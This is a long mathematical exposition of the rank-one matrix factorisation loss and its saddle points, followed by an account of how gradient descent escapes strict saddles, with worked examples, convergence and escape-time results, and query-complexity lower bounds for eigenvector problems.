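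## Rank-one matrix factorisation without constraints

Gradient descent on the sphere has to rescale x to unit length after every step, whereas most machine-learning models train without such a constraint. The eigenvector problem has an unconstrained version in which the loss itself fixes the length of x. Let M be a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0, such as a covariance matrix. The task is to minimise

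f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²

over all vectors x, where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The matrix xxᵀ has the entry xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. All its columns are multiples of x, so it has rank one (or zero, if x = 0), and minimising f means finding the matrix of this form that is closest to M.

Multiplying out the square gives

f(x) = ¼‖x‖⁴ − ½xᵀMx + ¼‖M‖².

Let x = su, where u is a unit vector and s is the length of x, and let ρ = uᵀMu be the Rayleigh quotient. The loss becomes ¼(s⁴ − 2s²ρ + ‖M‖²), which is lowest at s² = ρ, where it equals ¼(‖M‖² − ρ²). The best direction is therefore the one with the largest Rayleigh quotient, and the minimisers are x = ±√λ₁ v₁, where λ₁ is the leading eigenvalue of M and v₁ is the corresponding unit eigenvector.

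### The best low-rank approximation

This is the simplest case of a theorem that Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, credits to Eckart and Young (1936). Every matrix X, square or not, has a singular value decomposition

X = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …,

where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the wᵢ are too, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are not negative. The Eckart–Young theorem states that the first k terms of this sum form the closest matrix to X of rank at most k. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

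For k = 1, the proof starts with a candidate s·uwᵀ, where u and w are unit vectors. The best s is uᵀXw, which leaves a squared error of ‖X‖² − (uᵀXw)². This error is smallest when u and w are the top singular vectors, where uᵀXw reaches its maximum, σ₁. For a positive semidefinite M, the singular values are the eigenvalues, and the left and right singular vectors can both be taken to be the eigenvectors. The best rank-one approximation is therefore λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ, so allowing two different vectors instead of xxᵀ does not reduce the error.

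The theorem identifies the global minimum of f, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent can reach it. We need to find the other stationary points to determine that.

### Gradient, Hessian and stationary points

Differentiating the expanded loss once and then twice gives

∇f(x) = ‖x‖²x − Mx = (xxᵀ − M)x,

∇²f(x) = ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M.

(Jin and colleagues print the same two formulas for a loss with the prefactor ½, which would double them; ¼ is the prefactor that fits.)

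The gradient is zero when Mx = ‖x‖²x, so either x is zero or x is an eigenvector whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the stationary points are 0 and ±√λᵢ vᵢ for each positive λᵢ.

At √λᵢ vᵢ, the Hessian has eigenvalue 2λᵢ along vᵢ, so a change of length in either direction raises the loss. Along every other vⱼ its eigenvalue is λᵢ − λⱼ, which is half the curvature on the sphere, where the loss −xᵀAx had no factor ½. At the origin the Hessian is −M. The curvature along v₁ is therefore λᵢ − λ₁ at a spurious stationary point with eigenvalue λᵢ, and −λ₁ at the origin. Both are negative whenever λ₁ > λᵢ and M is not zero, so every spurious stationary point is a strict saddle with v₁ as a descent direction, and the landscape is benign.

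For M = diag(3, 1), the loss is ¼[(x₁² − 3)² + 2x₁²x₂² + (x₂² − 1)²], with five stationary points:

| Stationary points | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | −3, −1 | Local maximum |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2.25 | −2, 2 | Saddle point |
| (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0) | 0.25 | 6, 2 | Global minimum |

The minimum is 0.25 rather than zero because M has rank two, and the second eigenvalue contributes ¼λ₂² that no rank-one matrix can remove.

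### How large a step can be

A step of gradient descent multiplies the coefficient of x along vᵢ by

1 + η(λᵢ − ‖x‖²).

On the sphere, the corresponding factor was 1 + 2η(λᵢ − ρ), so ‖x‖² now takes the place of the Rayleigh quotient ρ. Near the origin, ‖x‖² is negligible, and the method behaves like the power method applied to I + ηM, without rescaling.

Near the minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the error along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue h by 1 − ηh, so the error shrinks only if η is below 2/h. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at the minimum is 2λ₁, so η must be below 1/λ₁. Each step then multiplies the error along v₂ by 1 − η(λ₁ − λ₂), which is always larger than the power method's factor of λ₂/λ₁. Gradient descent on f with a fixed step size therefore converges more slowly than the power method near the solution. Adding a large multiple of the identity to M slows both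 methods, but not gradient descent on the sphere.

The limit is sharp in a closely related problem, minimising ½(ab − σ)² over two numbers a and b. Liang and Montúfar (2026) show that gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every start in an explicit region if η < 1/σ, but from almost no start at all if η > 1/σ. Moon extends this result, showing that for ησ between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, almost every start in such a region leads to a cycle of two points. When a = b and σ = λ₁, the update is the same as that for f along v₁. For diag(3, 1) and η = 0.35, the first coordinate alternates between 1.51 and 1.89 in this cycle, on either side of √3 ≈ 1.73.

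Gradient descent with a step size below 1/λ₁ can still diverge if it starts too far from the origin, because the curvature grows with ‖x‖². Along v₁, it diverges once x² exceeds λ₁ + 2/η. With λ₁ = 3 and η = 0.1, the boundary is at 4.80, and a start at 5 moves to −6 and then to 13.8. The squared error causes this divergence, not the factorisation. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) considers convex losses on the product matrix with bounded gradients. For these losses, a single sufficiently small step size makes the loss converge from every starting point, because the total size of its rises and falls is finite.

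### A trajectory past the saddle

A small random start usually heads straight for the minimum. With M = diag(3, 1) and η = 0.2, the first coordinate grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step near the origin and the second by only 1.2. To see the saddle at (0, 1) at work, one has to start almost exactly in its direction, for example at (0.00001, 0.1):

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.100 | 2.495 |
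| 10 | 0.001 | 0.544 | 2.374 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.988 | 2.248 |
| 25 | 0.240 | 0.991 | 2.193 |
| 30 | 1.104 | 0.796 | 1.213 |
| 35 | 1.722 | 0.126 | 0.266 |
| 40 | 1.732 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

Between steps 17 and 23 the loss falls only from 2.252 to 2.235, but x₁ grows by about 40 per cent at every step, consistent with the Hessian eigenvalue of −2 (1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4). Once x₁ is no longer small, the descent finishes in about ten steps. If x₁ had started at exactly zero, the descent would have led to the saddle, as with x² − y².

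### Why the saddles exist

Since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ, the vectors x and −x have the same loss. Differentiating f(−x) = f(x) gives ∇f(−x) = −∇f(x). At x = 0 the gradient equals its own negative, so it is zero for any M. Because the eigenvalue λ₁ is positive, the loss decreases from the origin in both directions along the corresponding eigenvector. Symmetry alone does not make the origin a saddle, since ‖x‖² has the same symmetry and a minimum there.

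The other saddles have a similar origin. The loss f depends only on the squares of the coefficients c₁, …, cₙ along the eigenvectors, so changing the sign of c₁ leaves it unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along v₁ at any point with c₁ = 0. Minimising f over these points is the same problem with λ₁ removed, and its solutions are ±√λ₂ v₂. These solutions are also stationary points of the full problem, but there moving along v₁ decreases f. In general, each saddle solves a smaller eigenvector problem that leaves out at least one eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue.

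*Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a general theorem. If a group of linear transformations leaves a loss unchanged, any point that all of them leave in place is stationary, provided that the differences between points and their transformed copies span the whole space. The spanning condition is necessary because a function of two variables that is symmetric only under y → −y can still slope along the x-axis. Applying the theorem to one subspace at a time and solving for the remaining coordinates gives further stationary points.

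When M = uuᵀ, the objective's only stationary points are 0 and the minima ±u. Li and colleagues also describe the landscape away from these points. Within ½‖u‖ of the origin, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of at most −¼‖u‖². Within ⅛‖u‖ of either minimum, all its eigenvalues are at least ⅕‖u‖². Everywhere else, the gradient is at least a fixed fraction of ‖u‖³. The gradient can therefore be very small only near a minimum or near the origin, where gradient descent can escape along a direction of negative curvature.

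To find r directions at once, one replaces the unknown vector with a matrix X with r columns and minimises the loss ¼‖XXᵀ − M‖². Multiplying X on the right by any orthogonal r × r matrix Q (a rotation or a reflection) leaves XXᵀ unchanged. When r is at least 2, the minima therefore form a continuous family instead of the two isolated points of the rank-one case, and many of the saddles also form continuous families. If M has rank r, the Hessian at each minimum has r(r − 1)/2 zero eigenvalues (45 when r = 10), one for each independent rotation. For r at least 2, the loss is not convex even in a small neighbourhood of a minimum, although all the spurious stationary points are still strict saddles.

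Using two different factors enlarges the symmetry further. Valavi, Liu and Ramadge (2020), in *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited*, study ½‖X − WS‖², which is also the loss of a simple linear neural network. Replacing W by WA and S by A⁻¹S leaves the loss unchanged for any invertible A, including one that makes W very large and S very small. Such a rescaling keeps every saddle strict but can make its negative curvature arbitrarily weak. For singular values 3 and 1 and a single column, the curvature out of the second-best solution is −2 when the two factors have equal length, but only −0.08 after one grows tenfold and the other shrinks tenfold. Valavi and colleagues show that if WᵀW = SSᵀ at the start, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero) preserves this balance, and that the negative curvature at balanced saddles is uniformly bounded away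 from zero. The bound depends on the singular values and the gaps between them.

### Other losses with the same solutions

The quartic loss is one of several unconstrained ways to find eigenvectors. Kim (2018), in *An unconstrained framework for eigenvalue problems*, looks for the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A by minimising

½xᵀAx + (γ/2)(‖x‖ − 1)²,

where γ is positive and larger than minus the smallest eigenvalue. The non-zero stationary points are the eigenvectors of A with length γ/(γ + λ), so the length again reveals the eigenvalue. Every local minimum is global. The loss has a kink at the origin, but it falls in every direction from there.

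An older penalty used (‖x‖² − 1)² instead. Kim points out that for a positive definite A it fails if γ is smaller than all the eigenvalues, because zero is then the only stationary point. This is because xᵀAx + (γ/2)(‖x‖² − 1)² is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the quartic loss f with M = I − A/γ, which has non-zero stationary points only if M has a positive eigenvalue. Kim's version also grows quadratically instead of quartically, so distant starting points are no longer a problem. Gradient descent on it with any fixed step below 1/(λₘₐₓ + γ), where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of A, converges from every non-zero starting point, and it reaches a global minimum with probability one from a random starting point.

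For several directions at once, Eftekhari and Hauser (2018), in *PCA by Optimisation of Symmetric Functions has no Spurious Local Optima*, maximise the ratio

det(XᵀMX) / det(XᵀX)

over matrices X with p linearly independent columns. With one column this is the Rayleigh quotient. With more columns, it depends only on the subspace that the columns span, so they need not be perpendicular. The usual objective in PCA adds up the variances along the chosen directions, whereas the determinant multiplies them. For diag(3, 2, 1) and p = 2, the best pair of eigenvectors scores 3 + 2 = 5 on the first measure and 3 × 2 = 6 on the second. Both objectives have the same best subspace, and Eftekhari and Hauser prove that the determinant version has no spurious local optima and only strict saddles besides. The same holds for a whole family of objectives between the sum and the product.

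They are interested in sparse PCA rather than in replacing standard PCA software, which is already fast. Sparse PCA requires each direction to involve only a few variables, which is hard to combine with perpendicular columns. The theorem covers the problem without the sparsity requirement, so it does not guarantee that the sparse version is equally benign.

Li, Lu and Wang (2019), in *Coordinate-wise descent methods for leading eigenvalue problem*, change the method rather than the loss, minimising 4f one coordinate at a time. They were motivated by quantum many-body problems, where the matrix is too large to store. Each update uses a single column of the matrix, so it takes on the order of n operations instead of n². Their landscape analysis only requires λ₁ to be positive and larger than λ₂, so it still applies after subtracting cI from the matrix, with λ₂ < c < λ₁. This shift leaves the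 origin as the only saddle.

The loss is a polynomial of degree four in each coordinate, so finding the exact best move along one coordinate means solving a cubic equation. A greedy method, which always makes the best single-coordinate move, can jump away from a saddle. For the matrix diag(3, 1), it moves from the saddle (0, 1) to (√2, 1) in one step, lowering the loss from 2.25 to 1.25. The proof of this escape covers every non-zero saddle whose eigenvalue is smaller than the largest diagonal entry of the matrix. It does not show that the greedy method converges from every starting point, which was still an open question in 2019.

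In all the reported examples, coordinate-wise methods for this loss beat the power method. Adding a large multiple of the identity slowed the power method considerably but hardly affected the coordinate-wise methods. This can be consistent with the step-size analysis above because the shift raises the Hessian at the minimum only along v₁. If v₁ spreads over thousands of coordinates, the curvature along any one of them barely changes.

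### Absolute error

Squared error gives large deviations a heavy weight, so a few corrupted entries of M can move the solution a long way. Replacing the squares by absolute values reduces their influence, but the loss then has kinks wherever an entry of xxᵀ matches the corresponding entry of M. Guan and So (2024), in *ℓ1-norm rank-one symmetric matrix factorization has no spurious second-order stationary points*, analyse the case in which M is exactly zzᵀ for some non-zero vector z:

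g(x) = ½ Σᵢⱼ |xᵢxⱼ − zᵢzⱼ|.

At a kink there is no gradient, only a set of possible slopes. The function |x|, for instance, has the slopes −1 and 1 on the two sides of zero, and its set at zero contains everything in between. A point is stationary if zero belongs to this set. A Hessian may not exist either, so Guan and So use the second subderivative, which measures curvature directly from values of the loss. At a stationary point x and for a direction w, it is the smallest limit of

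[g(x + tw′) − g(x)] / (½t²)

as t shrinks to zero from above and w′ approaches w. For a smooth function it equals wᵀ∇²g(x)w. A second-order stationary point is a stationary point where this quantity is not negative in any direction.

The main result is easy to check by hand once the stationary points are known. Let ‖z‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values |zᵢ|, and let S(x) be the sum of the xᵢ, each multiplied by the sign of zᵢ. As long as no |xᵢ| exceeds |zᵢ|, the signs inside the absolute values are fixed and the loss simplifies to

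g(x) = ½(‖z‖₁² − S(x)²).

Guan and So prove that the spurious stationary points are exactly the points in this region with S(x) = 0. Moving a fraction t of the way from such a point to z gives S = t‖z‖₁ and a loss of ½‖z‖₁²(1 − t²). Along this line the curvature is −‖z‖₁², and the loss keeps falling until it reaches zero at z. The same is true towards −z. So every second-order stationary point is a global minimum, as with squared error.

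For z = (1, 1), however, the absolute-error loss has a line segment of spurious stationary points, from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), whereas the quartic loss has only one, the origin. The theorem also assumes that no entries of M are corrupted, although corruption is the main reason to use absolute error.

A simple algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the minimum. Guan and So know of no method that is certain to reach a second-order stationary point of a loss with such kinks. Existing theorems on how simple methods avoid saddles of non-smooth functions require each saddle to lie on a smooth surface, where the loss is smooth along the surface but changes sharply off it. Guan and So show that no such surface exists at (−1, 1) when z = (1, 1), so those theorems do not apply even in two dimensions.

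## How long gradient descent takes to leave a saddle point

When gradient descent passed the saddle (0, 1) in the last section, x₁ grew by about 40 per cent per step while the loss hardly changed. Gradient descent behaves similarly near a strict saddle of any smooth loss, and we can use the eigenvector problem to explain how long the loss stays nearly constant.

### Escape as a power method

Let x* be a strict saddle with Hessian H. Close to x*, the gradient at x is approximately H(x − x*), so a step of gradient descent changes the displacement z = x − x* according to

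zₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH)zₜ.

This is the power method without rescaling, applied to the matrix I − ηH. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues point out the resemblance in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L in absolute value and η is below 1/L, all eigenvalues of I − ηH are positive. The largest corresponds to the most negative eigenvalue of H, so gradient descent gradually turns towards the direction of most negative curvature without computing a Hessian.

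If the most negative eigenvalue is −μ, the displacement in that direction grows by a factor of 1 + ημ per step. Growing from r to R takes

log(R/r) / log(1 + ημ)

steps, or roughly log(R/r)/(ημ) when ημ is small. For the loss x² − y² and η = 0.1, the factor is 1.2, and the formula gives the 38 steps that y needed to grow from 0.001 to 1 in the first section. Starting ten times closer to the x-axis adds only 13 steps. Making the downward curvature ten times weaker raises the total to 349. Weak curvature is therefore a much more serious problem than an unlucky start.

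Escaping a saddle point is also easier than computing an eigenvector, because any downhill direction leads away from the saddle and gradient descent doesn't have to find the direction of most negative curvature. If two directions have the same negative curvature, the power method cannot separate them, but gradient descent leaves just as quickly.

### A random start in many dimensions

In the eigenvector problem, every spurious stationary point is orthogonal to v₁, and in high dimensions almost every random starting point is nearly orthogonal to it. The squared coefficients of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to one, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The tangent of the angle to v₁ is then about √d, which in a million dimensions gives an angle of about 89.9 degrees.

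Since a power step multiplies the tangent by at most λ₂/λ₁ when the eigenvalues are positive, bringing the angle down to 45 degrees takes about

log d / (2 log(λ₁/λ₂))

steps. The following table gives this number, rounded up, for a typical start in the worst case, where all eigenvalues other than λ₁ equal λ₂:

| Dimension d | λ₂/λ₁ = 0.5 | λ₂/λ₁ = 0.9 | λ₂/λ₁ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 33 | 344 |
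| 1,000,000 | 10 | 66 | 688 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 15 | 99 | 1,031 |

Each thousandfold increase in the dimension d adds the same number of steps. An unlucky start also adds few steps. About one start in a hundred has an overlap with v₁ at least 80 times smaller than 1/√d, which adds six or seven steps when λ₂/λ₁ is 0.5. Once the angle to v₁ is below 45 degrees, the number of further steps depends on the required accuracy but no longer on d.

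Alimisis and Vandereycken's convergence bound for gradient descent on the sphere is much more pessimistic, with a factor of 1/cos²θ₀, which is about d for a random start. One factor of √d comes from the small step size their theorem permits, and the other comes from applying the slow initial rate of progress to the whole path.

### Which starts lead to a saddle

In the eigenvector problem, gradient descent can at best reach a spurious stationary point if its starting point has no component along v₁. These starting points form a hyperplane, which has zero volume.

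Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle have measure zero, meaning that they occupy no volume. The result holds for any function f that has continuous second derivatives and whose gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, provided that the step size η is below 1/L.

The first step of the proof uses the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems. It implies that a trajectory can stay near the saddle for ever only if it lies on a certain smooth surface through the saddle. This surface has one dimension for each non-negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. At a strict saddle at least one eigenvalue is negative, so the surface has fewer than d dimensions and no volume. For x² − y², the surface is the x-axis.

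The rest of the proof runs gradient descent backwards. Gradient descent from a distant starting point converges to the saddle only if some later step lands on the surface. When η is below 1/L, a step cannot take two different points to the same place. If it did, the distance between the points would equal η times the difference between their gradients, which is at most ηL times the distance and so less than the distance itself. Each step therefore has a smooth inverse, which maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. This means that, for any given number of steps, the starting points that reach the surface in that many steps have zero volume. Combining these sets over all numbers of steps still gives zero volume, because there are only countably many of them.

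The quartic loss from the last section shows what can go wrong with longer steps. For M = diag(3, 1) and η = 0.2, each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + 0.2(3 − ‖x‖²), which is zero everywhere on the circle ‖x‖² = 8. From (2, 2), for example, one step leads to (0, −0.8), and the method then converges to the saddle at (0, −1). The largest curvature at (2, 2) is about 22, so a step size of 0.2 is far above the limit in the theorem. The bad starting points now include the line x₁ = 0, the circle, and further curves of points that land on the circle later, but their total area is still zero.

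Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, show that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every fixed step size, without assuming any bound on the curvature. Their theorem therefore covers the quartic loss, whose curvature grows without limit, and a version of it covers gradient descent on the sphere. The theorem has to exclude some step sizes η because, if the curvature in some direction is exactly 1/η throughout a region, a single step can send all of the region's points onto a lower-dimensional surface, from which they may converge to a saddle.

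Musat and Boumal also study backtracking line search, which tries a long step and shortens it until the loss falls enough. A tiny change in the starting point can change the chosen step size abruptly, so the older proof does not apply. They modify the procedure slightly so that, when the gradient is small, the search begins from the last accepted step size instead of the original long one. If the method converges, the step size must eventually stop changing, and the theory for fixed steps then applies. Only countably many sequences of step sizes are possible before that point, so the starting points that lead to a saddle still have measure zero for almost every initial step size.

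The 2016 theorem covered each saddle individually, and therefore only countable sets of them. Panageas and Piliouras removed this restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016). Their extension matters when several eigenvectors are sought at once, because many of the saddles then form continuous families. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to other methods, including coordinate descent with a fixed order of coordinates. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers coordinates in random order, under an additional condition on the saddles.

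All of these theorems concern the limit of infinitely many steps. They would still hold if leaving a saddle took a billion years.

### A chain of saddles can cost exponential time

A single saddle rarely delays gradient descent for very long. To be delayed k steps longer than usual, gradient descent must start (1 + ημ)ᵏ times closer to the bad surface, which is less likely by about the same factor. But several saddles in a row can make long delays certain, because the time gradient descent spends at one saddle can push it towards the bad surface of the next.

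Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, construct such a chain. In two dimensions, their basic building block is

- −ax₁² + bx₂² near the first saddle, at (0, 0);
- b(x₁ − 2)² − ax₂² near the second saddle, at (2, 0);
- b(x₁ − 2)² + b(x₂ − 2)² near the minimum, at (2, 2),

where b is larger than a and both are positive. The method leaves the first saddle along x₁, which grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηa per step. In the meantime x₂ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηb per step. At the second saddle the roles change, and x₂ is now the way out, but it starts from the tiny value that the first saddle left behind. If leaving the first saddle took T steps, x₂ needs at least (b/a)T steps to recover. The total time therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + b/a.

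In d dimensions, Du and colleagues line up d saddles, and gradient descent leaves each one along a different coordinate. Each coordinate shrinks until gradient descent reaches the saddle it leaves along that coordinate, so each additional saddle multiplies the total time by at least 1 + b/a. The proof uses a = 1 and b = e ≈ 2.72, which gives a factor of 3.72. With 10 saddles, gradient descent needs at least 136,000 steps, and with 20 saddles at least 68 billion.

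The pieces above do not fit together smoothly, so Du and colleagues join them with polynomials. They then reflect the resulting tube in every coordinate, which gives an octopus-like region with 2ᵈ equally good minima. Finally, they extend the function to the whole space. The resulting function is bounded, and its gradient and Hessian change at rates bounded by polynomials in d. Gradient descent started uniformly at random in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ needs exponentially many steps in d, for any fixed step size up to the usual limit. A similar result holds for a Gaussian start.

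In simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the loss fell in stages separated by flat stretches, one for each saddle. For plain gradient descent, each flat stretch was longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, which increased with b/a. Gradient descent with small random perturbations spent about the same time at each saddle.

Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, shows that the exponential delay can occur even in two dimensions. The saddles lie on a staircase in the plane, and the two coordinates take turns as the escape direction, so passing n saddles takes on the order of (b/a)ⁿ steps. The function has no second derivative at some points, so it is less smooth than the one by Du and colleagues. In simulations with nine saddles, plain gradient descent eventually stopped permanently at a saddle, because one coordinate came so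 close to the centre line that the computer rounded it to exactly the centre and it could not grow again. The theorems about measure zero assume exact arithmetic, and on a computer a long enough delay can become permanent. Adding Gaussian noise to each step solved the problem.

These examples are artificial. Du and colleagues place the minima outside the region where gradient descent starts, and they leave open whether a similar delay can occur when the minima are inside it. Their result does show that a benign landscape alone does not guarantee speed, since gradient descent is delayed even though it meets only strict saddles with a fixed amount of negative curvature and all the minima it can reach are equally good.

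The eigenvector problem also has long chains of saddles, but it doesn't have this compounding delay. For the quartic loss, the component along v₁ grows by a factor of 1 + η(λ₁ − λᵢ) per step near the saddle with eigenvalue λᵢ. It grows near every spurious stationary point, and faster than the component along any eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue. Time spent near v₃ therefore also helps gradient descent escape from v₂. In the construction by Du and colleagues, the directions that lead out of later saddles are those in which the earlier saddles attract most strongly. A loss can therefore have the same kinds of stationary points as the eigenvector problem without having a single direction that leads out of every saddle.

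### Random perturbations

A small random push at each saddle prevents the compounding delay, because it restores the components that earlier saddles shrank. Jin and colleagues analyse perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small Gaussian vector to the gradient at every step. They prove a bound on the time to reach a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes.

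With high probability, the method visits such a point within

L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, this is the classical bound for reaching any point with a small gradient, saddles included. Avoiding strict saddles therefore costs very little extra. The theorem does need the additional assumption about ρ, without which a negative curvature at one point might disappear a tiny distance away.

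Jin and colleagues explain the proof for a simpler variant, which adds a perturbation only when the gradient is small and the last perturbation was some time ago. The perturbation moves the current point to a random position in a small ball around it. Some positions in this ball lead to a long wait, and together they form what Jin and colleagues call the stuck region. Its shape can be complicated, but the proof only needs to show that it is thin, like a pancake:

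1. Take two points in the ball that differ only along the most negative direction of the Hessian, and run gradient descent from both.
2. If the loss barely falls in either run, neither run can have moved far. Over t steps, the distance from the start is at most √(2ηtD), where D is the total fall in the loss.
3. The difference between the two runs nevertheless grows by a factor of about 1 + ημ per step, as in the power method. After enough steps, the two points would have to be further apart than step 2 allows.
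4. At least one of the runs must therefore have lowered the loss considerably, so two points in the stuck region cannot be far apart in this direction.

If w is the thickness of the stuck region relative to the radius of the ball, a random point lands in it with probability at most w√(d/π). In a million dimensions, a relative thickness of one millionth gives a probability of at most 0.06 per cent. The factor √d also appears for a random start of the power method, because a random push in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in any given direction. Since w shrinks exponentially with the wait, a wait proportional to log d is enough to offset the factor √d.

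Each successful escape and each step with a large gradient lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount. The loss can't fall below f*, so the total number of steps is bounded.

The logarithmic factors in this proof include the fourth power of a logarithm that contains d. *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) gives a bound with explicit constants, in which d appears only inside a single logarithm. Each escape takes about (8L/√(ρε)) log(16dM/p) steps, where M is the maximum number of escapes and p is the permitted probability of failure. But the paper's bound on the number of escapes is larger, so its bound on the total number of steps grows like ε^(−5/2) instead of ε⁻². At ε = 0.0001, this makes the bound 100 times larger, ignoring constants and logarithms.

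### Why the number of steps must grow with the dimension

*On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht, 2017) proves that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on log d, even for the eigenvector problem with a large eigengap. The dependence is therefore not specific to the power method or to the way the earlier bound was proved. Plain gradient descent can reach a small gradient without it, and for convex losses the usual bounds on gradient methods do not depend explicitly on d.

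Their result applies to any algorithm that learns about a symmetric d × d matrix M through queries. In each round, the algorithm chooses a vector v and receives the exact product Mv. This product is half the gradient of vᵀMv, so a query is a gradient evaluation. The algorithm may use randomness and unlimited computation, and each query may depend in any way on all previous answers. After T queries it must return a unit vector with a Rayleigh quotient close to λ₁. The power method, Lanczos, and gradient descent on the sphere all fit this description.

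Let γ be the eigenvalue ratio, meaning that every eigenvalue except λ₁ has absolute value at most γλ₁. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an algorithm that succeeds with constant probability on every such matrix needs at least on the order of

log d / log(1/γ)

queries, provided that γ is below some constant. The power method needs the same order of steps, so for large eigengaps no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor.

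The hard matrices are random ones with a planted spike,

M = sθθᵀ + W/√d,

where θ is a random unit vector and W is a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries on and above the diagonal. (A later section covers the statistical problem of detecting such a spike.) The noise W/√d has eigenvalues between about −2 and 2. If s is large, the leading eigenvalue of M is close to s and γ is about 2/s. A vector with a Rayleigh quotient near λ₁ must then point largely along θ, so an algorithm that solves the eigenvector problem also finds the spike.

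Finding the spike takes time because the first query is almost blind. Any fixed unit vector v has an overlap with θ of only about 1/√d. The answer is

Mv = s(θᵀv)θ + Wv/√d,

in which the useful part has a length of about s/√d, whereas the noise has a length of about one. Using this answer as the next query raises the overlap to about s/√d, a gain of a factor s. After a few rounds the overlap is large, and the number of rounds is proportional to log d / log s.

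The harder part of the proof is showing that no choice of queries can gain much more per round. Simchowitz and colleagues use the overlaps of the past queries to bound how much information the answers so far can contain about θ, and then use that bound to limit the next overlap. A standard version of the argument allows the overlap to grow by a factor of about log d per round, which only gives a lower bound of order log d / log log d. A sharper measure of information removes the log log d factor. That measure is sensitive to rare events in which a query is very informative, so the proof excludes those events and bounds their probability separately.

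The result describes growth with d, and its constants are weak. For s = 20, the power method needs about three steps when d is one million, but the explicit inequality in the proof rules nothing out after two queries.

The logarithm arises because almost all starting points are nearly orthogonal to v₁, as the saddles are, and the gradient there contains very little information about v₁. Distance from the solution does not explain it, since every starting point is within 90 degrees of v₁ or −v₁. On a convex loss, a small gradient at a point far from the minimum guarantees that the loss is already nearly optimal. Near v₂ the gradient is also small, but the loss exceeds its minimum by almost the whole eigengap. The power method no longer needs the log d steps if it starts from a guess that already has a fixed overlap with v₁.

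Benign non-convex problems are slightly harder than convex ones for gradient methods. The difference is small because log d only triples when the dimension d grows from a thousand to a billion. Deterministic algorithms need d queries in the worst case, as Simchowitz and colleagues note, because d − 1 answers leave one direction of the matrix unexplored. Algorithms that choose random queries without using earlier answers also need a number of queries proportional to d. A logarithmic query count therefore requires both a random start and queries that use earlier answers.

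*A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (2026) proves a similar limit for deterministic methods that also use second derivatives. For any such method, there is a smooth function with a saddle at the origin whose value is no lower than the saddle's at each of the first (d − 1)/2 queries. The proof rotates the function so that its downhill direction is perpendicular to everything the method has tried so far. This argument fails if the method picks a random direction, because the function can't be arranged in advance to be perpendicular to it.

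For small eigengaps, the power method is no longer optimal. Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht (2018), in *Tight Query Complexity Lower Bounds for PCA*, prove a lower bound of order

k log d / √g

for finding the top k eigenvectors, where g is the relative eigengap and d is large enough compared with k and 1/g. A block version of the Lanczos algorithm achieves this rate. The proof again uses a planted spike, but now one so weak that its eigenvalue barely stands out from the noise. Each query then increases the squared overlap by a factor of only about 1 + C√g, where C is a constant. For k = 1, g = 0.01 and a million dimensions, log d / √g is 138, up to a constant factor, compared with 688 steps for the power method. The square root is the same one that shift-and-invert achieves, so accelerated methods cannot improve on it in general.

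*The Empirical Spectral Distribution of i.i.d. Random Matrices with Random Perturbations* (2024) carries the approach over to matrices that are not symmetric.

### Lower bounds for general losses

The eigenvector problem shows how the number of steps must depend on d, but not how it must depend on ε for a general loss, a question Jin and colleagues left open in 2019. For losses whose gradient and Hessian both change at a limited rate, accelerated versions of perturbed gradient descent need only about ε^(−7/4) gradients, up to logarithmic factors, instead of ε⁻². The best lower bound at the time was ε^(−12/7), and it applied only to deterministic algorithms, whereas most methods for escaping saddles use randomness.

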